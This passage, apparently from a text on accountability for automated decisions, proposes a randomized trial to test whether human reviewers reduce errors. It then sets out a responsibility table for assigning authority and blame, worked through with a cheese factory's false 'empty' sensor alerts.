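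The drone experiment gives Green some support, since performance improved only when people had no real choice left. But those participants had no information that the AI lacked, and review is least useful in that situation.

A trial could settle part of the dispute. An agency could take a few thousand old cases and assign each at random to the system alone, to a reviewer under current conditions, or to a reviewer with enough time, independent evidence and protection from penalties. Experts who don't know which group a case came from would count the remaining errors. If the system alone gets 5% of cases wrong and well-equipped reviewers reduce this to 3%, about 1,500 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If well-equipped reviewers didn't reduce errors, the case for requiring them would be weak. If they did but reviewers under current conditions didn't, the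 law should specify reviewers' working conditions.

The trial would not test Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, because every group would use the same system. Testing that claim requires comparing agencies that must provide human oversight with similar agencies that need not, to see whether agencies with the requirement adopt systems with higher error rates or test them less. Records of who lost their job, paid compensation or changed a design after each failure would show whether blame moves to front-line staff.

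Until such evidence exists, Green's demand for proof beforehand is reasonable and compatible with giving reviewers real powers. An agency that cannot show that its reviewers catch planted errors should not count them as a safeguard.

### A responsibility table

A responsibility table extends the role map. For each decision, the designer writes down a name or a post in answer to four questions:

1. Who may change this decision?
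2. Who may stop the system?
3. Who answers for the data?
4. Who answers for the design?

A fifth entry records who would get the blame today. The designer can find this out from past incident reports or by describing an incident to managers, as at the cheese factory. If that person could not have changed the result, the organisation has to raise their authority or lower their responsibility. Authority has to be practical, so raising it may mean giving the person information or time.

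The table should also include people who never touch the controls. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that people who help produce or deploy a system can count among its controllers and share responsibility for its behaviour, even if they are far away when it acts. If nobody is named in the fourth answer, lowering the operator's responsibility could leave nobody responsible.

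The row below is for the cheese factory's decision to flush a container after an "empty" alert. The entry for who designed the alert is an assumption, because that information is not in the study.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who may change the decision? | The operator, who can check the container first, which takes about 15 minutes |
| Who may stop the system? | The operator; production-line workers can only ask |
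| Who answers for the data? | Maintenance staff for the sensor, and whoever fills a container for recording when |
| Who answers for the design? | The process engineer, who lets a single sensor declare a container empty |
| Who gets the blame today? | The operator |

The operator formally has enough authority, since nothing forbids checking an alert. But checking every alert would take far more work than it is worth, so the operator needs to know which ones to check. The screen could show how long ago someone filled the container, and the software could prompt for confirmation when an alert comes much sooner than usual. These changes would give the operator more authority in the few cases where judgement is useful.

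For all the other alerts, the factory should lower the operator's responsibility. A written rule could state that an operator who follows an ordinary alert is not responsible for spoiled milk, and that the loss comes out of the engineer's budget. At one false alert a month, the losses come to about 60,000 shekels a year, which is roughly the most the engineer should spend each year on a second sensor. The operator would still be responsible for ignoring a request for confirmation, just as a safety driver is responsible for watching television.

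Everyone named in the row should agree to it before the system starts. If the engineer refuses, nobody yet answers for the design, and the factory can settle that before it loses any milk. The row needs review whenever the sensors, software or staffing change. At Uber, removing the second employee should have prompted such a review, because it left one driver responsible for work two people had been doing.
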